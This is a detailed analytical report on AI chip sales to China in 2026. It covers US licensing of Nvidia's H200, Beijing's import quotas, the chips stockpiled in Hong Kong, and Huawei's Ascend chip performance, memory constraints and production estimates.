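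The shortage seems to have softened Beijing's position. *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* (Liu, September 2026) reported that the government might let firms buy the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia had just unveiled. *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) said the technology ministry had asked companies how many they wanted and for what purpose, and had told some that it intended to approve the purchases. The card uses the Blackwell design and has 84 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 40-billion-weight model in the example above.

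Within weeks, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total. Stan adds that the firms wanted the cards mainly for inference and that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in early 2027.

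Nvidia cannot make nearly that many. One of Reuters' sources said buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three largest. Bloomberg's sources expected tens of thousands of cards, roughly 1% of the orders, over the following few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. By December Chinese orders had passed ten million and Nvidia planned to make six million cards over one to two years, according to 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, a Korean news report. That plan would allow larger deliveries later if Nvidia can get the factory capacity.

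The order totals are a poor measure of what Chinese firms would buy, because a customer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for ten times as much. Ten million cards at $11,000 each would cost $110 billion, and few of the buyers can have planned to pay their share of that. The supply figures are more informative, and they suggest that the RTX Pro 5500 will add almost nothing to Chinese computing power before 2027.

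Some buyers now want the cards for training too. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (Liu, December 2026) reported that ByteDance and other companies had found they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. The Korean account describes only early tests on small models, and notes that linking many weaker cards uses more electricity and costs more to run. The method is still a useful fallback for firms that have trained their models on rented chips abroad, because the US began requiring licences for much of that capacity in November.

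### The cases for and against selling weaker chips

Supporters argue that these sales keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese programmers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA, and moving that software to another maker's chips later is slow and expensive. Each sale also gives Nvidia money that might otherwise help Huawei design a better chip. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the July 2025 reversal by saying that the US should sell China enough to get its developers hooked.

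Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips despite the progress of Chinese ones, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Both claims can be true, because Huang was describing current sales, while Epoch AI was describing the chips that firms use, including those bought years ago.

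Opponents reply that the weaker chips supply what China lacks most, the capacity to serve models. The 1.3 million H20s in the reported orders would together have the arithmetic speed of about 195,000 H100s but the memory speed of about 1.55 million, which is why the two sides can disagree about the same chip. The sale would look modest to an official who considered only TPP, but it would be one of the largest additions to capacity that a cloud company wanting to run chatbots could buy.

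The dependence argument also assumes that a Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead, which requires Huawei to have chips to spare. 정 reports that in September 2026 Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company was limiting sales abroad because it could hardly meet demand at home. As long as Chinese makers can sell everything they produce, an extra Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's total and takes little business from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay.

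Supporters could answer that programmers' habits will last longer than the chip shortage. If Chinese factories eventually make enough chips, a generation of developers trained on CUDA would be worth more to Nvidia than it is now. Rhodium Group, a research firm, considers it premature to call the controls a failure, but describes their results as patchy and notes that American companies have lost business in China because of them.

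The larger weakness in the dependence argument is that Beijing can influence how dependent Chinese firms become. It steered them away from the H20 and made them cancel orders for the 6000D, then considered letting in the RTX Pro 5500 when computing power was scarce. By admitting foreign chips during a shortage and blocking them when it wants to help its own industry, Beijing can get much of the capacity without lasting dependence. For the period up to December 2026, the opponents have the better case. Even the three companies that ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500s plan to move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 정 cites.

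## The H200: approval needed from both Washington and Beijing

Nvidia's H200 is far more powerful than the chips the company redesigned for China, and it suits both training and serving. It has full-speed links, does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and has 141 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Running the 40-billion-weight model from the H20 example, an H200 would read a 10,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer in about 4.6 seconds, compared with 7.7 for an H20.

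A firm in mainland China needs approval from both Washington and Beijing to get H200s, and Beijing's has been harder to obtain. By November 2026 Washington had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands, but Beijing had allowed in only tens of thousands. Press reports often blur the difference between chips the US has approved, chips Nvidia has shipped and chips a Chinese firm has running in a data centre.

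### The American licence

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. His decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). The US government would take 25% of each sale, up from the 15% it had asked for on the H20.

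The government collects this money as an import duty. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, but the January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips and pay the 25% duty before sending them to China, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose to tax the import.

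The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States. Besides the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names AMD's MI325X as an example. That chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under the rule's limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose the limit to include it.

A licensed H200 has to pass through these steps to reach a data centre in mainland China:

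1. The Chinese buyer signs a purchase order, which can be conditional on the licence. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade regulations, showed in August 2026 that applicants had to submit such an order.
2. Nvidia applies to BIS and certifies that the sale meets the conditions.
3. BIS and other US agencies approve or reject the application.
4. Nvidia imports the chips from Taiwan and pays the duty.
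5. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, to confirm that the chips are no faster than Nvidia told BIS.
6. Nvidia exports the chips to China, which under US export rules includes Hong Kong.
7. The buyer gets permission from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), to bring them into the mainland.

The certifications in the second step cover supply, volume and use:

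- **Supply.** Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced kind meant for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports of a chip model to China can come to no more than half of what American customers have received for use at home since the model went on sale.
- **Users.** The chips must not go to military users, weapons programmes or organisations on the Entity List, and none of these may use the chips remotely.
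- **Rented capacity.** The exporter must give BIS a list of the Chinese customers that will rent the chips over a network, and describe how the buyer screens them.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to any user whom the exporter has not disclosed to BIS, unless BIS agrees.

The volume condition probably limits exports to China to a nearly fixed total. American customers have had less reason to buy H200s since Nvidia introduced more powerful chips in late 2024, and lower American sales reduce the number that can be exported. Exporting 880,000 chips would require earlier American sales of about 1.76 million of the same models.

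The condition on trained models could be awkward for Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would require it to get BIS's permission before doing so with a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

These conditions are strict on paper, but most of them depend on what the buyer tells Nvidia. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the United States, but once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, BIS has few ways to find out who uses it.

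In the January rule, BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. ByteDance might therefore get a licence to install H200s in China, but would probably be refused one for Malaysia.

### How Chinese buyers commented on the conditions

Alibaba and ByteDance had a chance to comment on draft US conditions for H200 sales. Around early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent proposed national security conditions to Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. He combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several US agencies. Teter described this process to Congress in an interview on 2 December 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview*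 (2026).

The committee's Republican majority wrote in its summary that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. The evidence so far is weaker than that, because it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026). The department replied that licensing officials regularly discuss proposed conditions with individual applicants and that the final conditions were strict, according to a Reuters report relayed by Sputnik's *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026).

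BIS had a practical reason to consult the buyers, because they have to screen their cloud customers and disclose who those customers are, and a licence is useless if no buyer will accept its terms. But BIS wrote the conditions to stop these buyers from misusing the chips, and consulting them gave them a chance to argue for weaker conditions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the buyers succeeded without seeing the drafts and edits.

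Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell them H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee describes as reported front companies. When lawmakers asked about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. His answer is hard to reconcile with the rule, which bars military users inside China as well as outside it.

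### What Washington approved, firm by firm

For most of 2026 the public knew only that about ten Chinese firms had US approval. In July, Kessler told a congressional hearing that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of the applications, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 19 November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS's records under a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

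The records cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026 and combine Nvidia's chips with AMD's. Sellers asked to ship 3,444,160 chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Share of all approvals | Status on 11 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% | not shipped |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | not shipped |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | not shipped |
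| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | 0.5% | not shipped |
| Other buyers | 607,868 | 69% | not shipped |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% | |

Every approval had the status "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The table therefore shows what firms were allowed to buy, and as of 11 May none had received a chip under these licences. The other buyers probably include ByteDance, since sources told Reuters in May that Washington had cleared it to buy H200s.

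Sellers applied to send Alibaba and its subsidiaries 948,950 chips, more than a quarter of all those requested, but BIS had approved only 8% of them. It had approved every chip that sellers requested for Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026). BIS may have had doubts about Alibaba, or it may not have finished reviewing the company's remaining applications by May. Alibaba may also have asked for more than it needed, since a purchase order that lapses without a licence costs the buyer little.

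Another reason the total of 3.44 million probably overstates demand is that it may include some chips twice. Caixin notes that the applications covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A transfer can involve a chip that another seller has already applied to export.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the US Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. His percentage is right, but it describes approvals rather than deliveries. The department responded that its January rule adds security requirements that applicants must meet to qualify for case-by-case review. Both statements appear in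 AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report.

Some of the buyers were added to the military list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law, as cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list also does not by itself prohibit exports. McGuire's criticism is strongest for companies that were already on the list when BIS cleared their licences, because the January rule excludes military users and BIS had an official warning about them.

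The BIS figures differ from an earlier press estimate. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That fits Alibaba's 75,000 but not Tencent's 150,000. Most likely, the newspaper counted only Nvidia chips, while the BIS total for each firm also includes AMD's MI325X. A firm with licences for 100,000 H200s and 50,000 MI325Xs would match both figures. The newspaper's sources may also have described a single licence when a firm and its subsidiaries held several. The BIS records are better evidence of the total that Washington approved.

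### Beijing's import block

US approval made almost no difference to Chinese buyers in the first half of 2026 because Beijing did not let the orders through. Every purchase needed the NDRC's consent, which it gave case by case. In May, when Washington had cleared about ten firms, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had yet to bring in any revenue from China and that she was unsure whether Beijing would allow any imports. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few".

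Officials in Beijing worried that a flood of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry, and they said foreign chips could be a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first concern is the more convincing explanation for the block, because officials later let in some H200s when computing power was short, and a shortage doesn't make a chip more secure.

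Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had separately banned foreign AI chips from new data centre projects with any state funding. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide case by case on those closer to completion.

This ban is broad because local governments in China have subsidised many data centres. It gives Chinese chip makers customers that Nvidia cannot compete for, even if Washington permits the sales. A company such as Tencent can still put foreign chips in a data centre it pays for itself, but only if the NDRC approves the purchase. An independent model developer that rents capacity in a state-funded data centre has to use whatever Chinese chips the operator has.

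### The July quotas

Beijing loosened its block in July 2026. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, The Information reported on 8 July. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. It also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) in the South China Morning Post.

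The government had not settled the total, but The Information reported that it might be below 200,000. That is less than 23% of what BIS had approved by May. The Straits Times points out that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Chinese officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and favour Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This division makes sense for a government that wants both leading AI models and a domestic chip industry. Chinese chips had yet to match the H200 in training, and reserving inference for Chinese makers gives them a large and lasting market.

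Analysts quoted by Feng called the quotas a middle-ground solution that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chip makers improved their products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. If these analysts are right, the permission will last only until domestic chips fill that gap, so a firm cannot safely plan several years of training around the H200.

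### Ten thousand chips each

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, the Financial Times reported. By early November several major internet companies had obtained about that many, according to one of Reuters' sources.

For Tencent, 10,000 chips is under 7% of what Washington had approved. That many H200s would still make a useful training cluster, able to repeat DeepSeek-V3's two-month training run in about 12 days at the same efficiency. Their combined arithmetic speed matches that of about 67,000 H20s. The reports describe deliveries but do not establish how many of the chips the companies had installed and switched on.

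Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, and regulators directed them to Hong Kong. Washington treats the city as part of China, so a US licence for China covers it. Beijing can still count chips there as outside the mainland market, which it wants to keep for Chinese chipmakers. Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen could then use the chips remotely.

Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not power the H200 chips that companies were supposed to keep there. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need around 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. A firm can therefore hold a US licence, pay for its chips and follow Beijing's instructions, and still lack the electricity to run them.

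### The stock in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia itself held around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The two figures probably include much of the same stock, so adding them would overstate the total.

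Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese firms had not yet bought most of these chips. Kress told analysts that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure may include some H20s, which are also Hopper chips. Nvidia does not publish the price of an H200, but on the unofficial market in late 2025 an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan, or about $35,000 per chip including a share of the server. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 to 95,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion.

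| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS, including AMD chips | 879,868 | 11 May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia | perhaps 70,000 to 95,000 | quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Delivered to the mainland | about 10,000 for each of several firms | early November 2026 |
| Installed and running | no published count | |

If "several" means five or six firms, deliveries to the mainland came to 50,000 or 60,000 chips, which is close to the estimate from Nvidia's sales. The difference could be chips that customers bought and left in Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure is the least certain of these because it comes from two unnamed sources, but even half of it would be several times what Nvidia appears to have sold.

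Prices on the mainland support the view that Beijing was the main obstacle by the autumn. One person told Reuters that at the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could freely import from a stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Some buyers used intermediaries and indirect routes, which brought in small quantities.

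### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November Kress told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Two days later, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s despite having some licences. Kress spoke as interim chief executive because Huang had resigned the week before the call; by early December he was chief executive again, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026).

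The $2.4 billion in sales that quarter compared with $50 million for the H20 a year earlier. At the 25% rate, those sales could have brought the US Treasury as much as $600 million. Both Nvidia and the US government therefore gave up substantial revenue when the shipments ended.

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's block is enough to explain the halt commercially, since Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong and Chinese officials admitted them about 10,000 at a time. Political pressure in Washington may also have contributed, since lawmakers were already questioning the company's sales to China. The halt came two days before Mast published the licence records, so their publication cannot have caused it.

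The chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States. A Chinese firm that has paid for its chips and holds them under a valid licence mainly needs the NDRC's approval to move them to the mainland. If Nvidia still owns the chips, the buyer also needs Nvidia to resume sales.

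## Huawei's Ascend chips: performance, supply and orders

Chinese firms can buy Huawei's Ascend accelerators without an American export licence or a Chinese import permit, but Huawei cannot make enough of them. Analysts expect Huawei to outsell every other AI chip supplier in China in 2026, including Nvidia. Yet Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascends Huawei makes this year will together have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes.

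### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, is roughly two processors from the older 910B in one package. In 2026 Huawei introduced the Ascend 950 in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT. Both have the same processor, but the 950DT has much faster memory.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Power, with share of server (kW) |
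|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 320–390 | none | 64 | 1.6 | about 0.7 |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | none | 128 | 3.2 | about 1.4 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | probably similar to the 950DT |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | about 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | about 1.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | about 1.3 |

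The 16-bit figures for the 950 assume that its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, which is the usual ratio. The power figures for the Ascends are rough because they are derived from estimates for whole data centres. For example, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a site with 123,000 H100-equivalents of 910Cs uses 221 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per 910C. The 950DT's power figure is a range because it is based on a planned building in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and depends on how many of the building's racks Huawei fills.

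The 950 is slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic because Huawei shrank the processor. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. But the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which many developers now use to run their models.

The two versions of the 950 suit the two phases of inference, reading the prompt and writing the answer. Running the 40-billion-weight model from the H20 example, either chip would read a 10,000-token prompt in 0.8 seconds. The 950DT would then write a 500-token answer in 5 seconds, and the 950PR would take 12.5. A firm with both can use the 950PR for prompts and keep the scarcer 950DT for answers.

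On paper, the 950DT is better than the H20, with the same memory speed and more than three times the arithmetic speed. But it is much weaker than Nvidia's current chips. The B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT and reads its memory twice as fast. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one B300 does the serving work of three to five Ascends. This estimate is plausible because serving depends on both arithmetic and memory speed. Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice.

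Huawei has also raised its Ascend prices. In September 2026 it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price of a 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the price of a 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, a Chinese news report.

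At those prices, a 950DT costs more than twice as much as a 910C, which has 80% of the 950DT's memory speed and is faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Some buyers will pay the difference for the 950DT's 8-bit arithmetic and faster links, but others may have little choice once Huawei runs out of parts for the 910C. The H200 is more expensive still, with an October price in mainland China about three times that of a 950DT.

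### Joining chips into supernodes

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by using more of them. It joins hundreds or thousands of Ascends through a fast internal network so they work as one machine, called a supernode. The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, has 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Nvidia's closest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
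|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (thousand trillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | about 540 | about 145 | 3.7 |

This is why press reports such as heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* say that Huawei's system beats Nvidia's. It does, but it has more than five times as many chips and uses 2.2 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation.

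The extra electricity that Ascend chips need costs little compared with the chips. Matching one Nvidia rack takes about 231 Ascend 910Cs, which draw roughly 180 kilowatts more than the rack. Running them all year uses an extra 1.6 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 630,000 yuan at an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The 910Cs would cost about 25 million yuan, so the extra electricity adds about 2.5% of their price each year. SemiAnalysis notes that since about 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has, so it makes sense for Huawei to economize on things other than power.

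Huawei's need for memory is a bigger problem. Those 231 chips hold about 30 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 14 terabytes in the Nvidia rack. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much HBM as Nvidia to do the same amount of arithmetic, and HBM is the component it has most trouble getting.

Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, is due in late 2026 and can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. At full size, it would about match the 8-bit arithmetic speed of 23 Nvidia racks, which together hold about 1,640 chips. It would draw between 11 and 15 megawatts, compared with about 3.3 for the racks, and its cards would cost about $305 million at the September price.

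These totals overstate what such a large machine can do on a single task. In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data at 400 gigabytes a second even when all the others are sending too. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it arranges the Atlas 950 in layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. A chip can send 1,000 gigabytes a second into this network, but data for a distant chip must cross several shared links and may be delayed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

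Large supernodes suit some models better than others. At one byte each, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro need the memory of at least 12 Ascend 950DTs, so its operator has to split the model across chips. Like many recent models, V4-Pro is divided into parts called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. If the experts are spread over many chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them. This helps only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips.

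The known installations so far are much smaller than 8,192 chips. Huxiu reported in October that DeepSeek and Huawei are developing a 128-chip supernode for the Ascend 950. A cluster that Huawei and China Telecom opened in Shanghai in September can hold up to 1,024 950DTs, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Smaller machines are easier to keep running because they have fewer switches and optical links that can fail.

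### What limits Huawei's output

An Ascend chip consists of processors and memory packaged together. Until recently, Huawei got many of the processors and much of the memory from abroad. In 2024 it bought about $500 million worth of processor wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found TSMC processors and Korean high-bandwidth memory. Huawei now depends far more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

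SMIC also has trouble with yield, the share of processors on each wafer that work. Larger processors have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If *D* is the average number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the processor's area, a simple formula is:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre pieces and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimetre pieces. A wafer also fits more of the smaller pieces, so it would produce 3.3 times as many working ones. A 950 has about two-thirds of a 910C's computing power by Epoch AI's measure, so Huawei would get roughly twice as much computing power from each wafer. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, and manufacturers can often sell a flawed processor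 by switching off the broken part, but the calculation shows why Huawei would choose a smaller, slower chip.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C eight. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 7.6 million, including those it lost in packaging. The rest was enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled HBM probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

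Chinese HBM is only starting to replace this stockpile. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator, so much of this year's expansion won't increase the supply of Ascends until 2027.

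The shortage explains the design of the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in large quantities. The September price increases also suggest that memory is the main limit. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes them to the sharply rising cost of HBM.

Even with more HBM, Huawei could soon run short of processors unless factory capacity also grew. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC's most advanced stable production line was running at over 93% of capacity.

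### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates for 2025 agree closely. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's production at 805,000 Ascend chips, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000. They may not be independent, since Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate for each chip and converts it into H100-equivalents, both by arithmetic speed and by memory speed.

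| Chip and source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents, arithmetic | H100-equivalents, memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| 910C, mostly stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 | 411,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 | about 1,150,000 |

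Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would have 6% of that computing power at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Huawei compares better on total memory bandwidth, but the 1.3 million Nvidia H20s that Chinese firms reportedly ordered in spring 2025 would have provided more bandwidth than Huawei's output, equal to that of about 1.55 million H100s.

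About 43% of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 comes from chips with foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of this memory to run out this year, so growth in 2027 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, only slightly more than this year's total and about 1% of what Nvidia will be making by then. The estimate leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, so Huawei could exceed it by continuing to make them.

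The Council on Foreign Relations has claimed that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is too pessimistic if Huawei's total output is anywhere near 4% of Nvidia's. The claim fits Epoch AI's figures only if it counts just the Ascends with Chinese HBM, which come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

### Who has ordered them

Orders for Huawei's Ascend chips rose sharply after April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4, a model it had adapted to run on them. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that year, fewer than customers wanted, according to Invezz's *Huawei Ascend 950 chip demand surges after DeepSeek V4 launch* (2026).

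- **ByteDance** committed more than $5.6 billion to Ascends in 2026, after buying almost none before, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*. Huawei is now its largest supplier of AI chips.
- **Alibaba and Tencent** placed large orders for the 950PR, but the reports give no amounts. Both paid deposits in April to secure Huawei's new chips, as did ByteDance.
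- **DeepSeek** plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs.
- **Huawei** needs chips for its own cloud business. In June it planned to start offering the 950DT there in August, ahead of the original schedule, according to TrendForce (2026).

ByteDance's $5.6 billion order alone could take most of the 950PRs. At 60,000 to 80,000 yuan each, it would buy 470,000 to 630,000 chips, or 63% to 84% of planned shipments. Alibaba and Tencent also expect large deliveries, so some of ByteDance's money probably pays for other Ascend chips or complete servers.

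Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, but the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's production estimate would be worth more than $20 billion at the prices reported in 2026. The gap may be partly due to discounts for large customers, chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres instead of selling, and the September price rises, which came after the forecast. Still, the gap is large enough that Epoch AI's estimate may be too high.

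Huawei also sells some of its capacity to customers abroad. In November a cluster of 950DTs opened in the southern port of Shantou to process requests that foreign users send over undersea cables. The project cost 1 billion yuan, enough to buy at most 4,000 cards, so the cluster takes few cards away from Chinese buyers.

### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 chips

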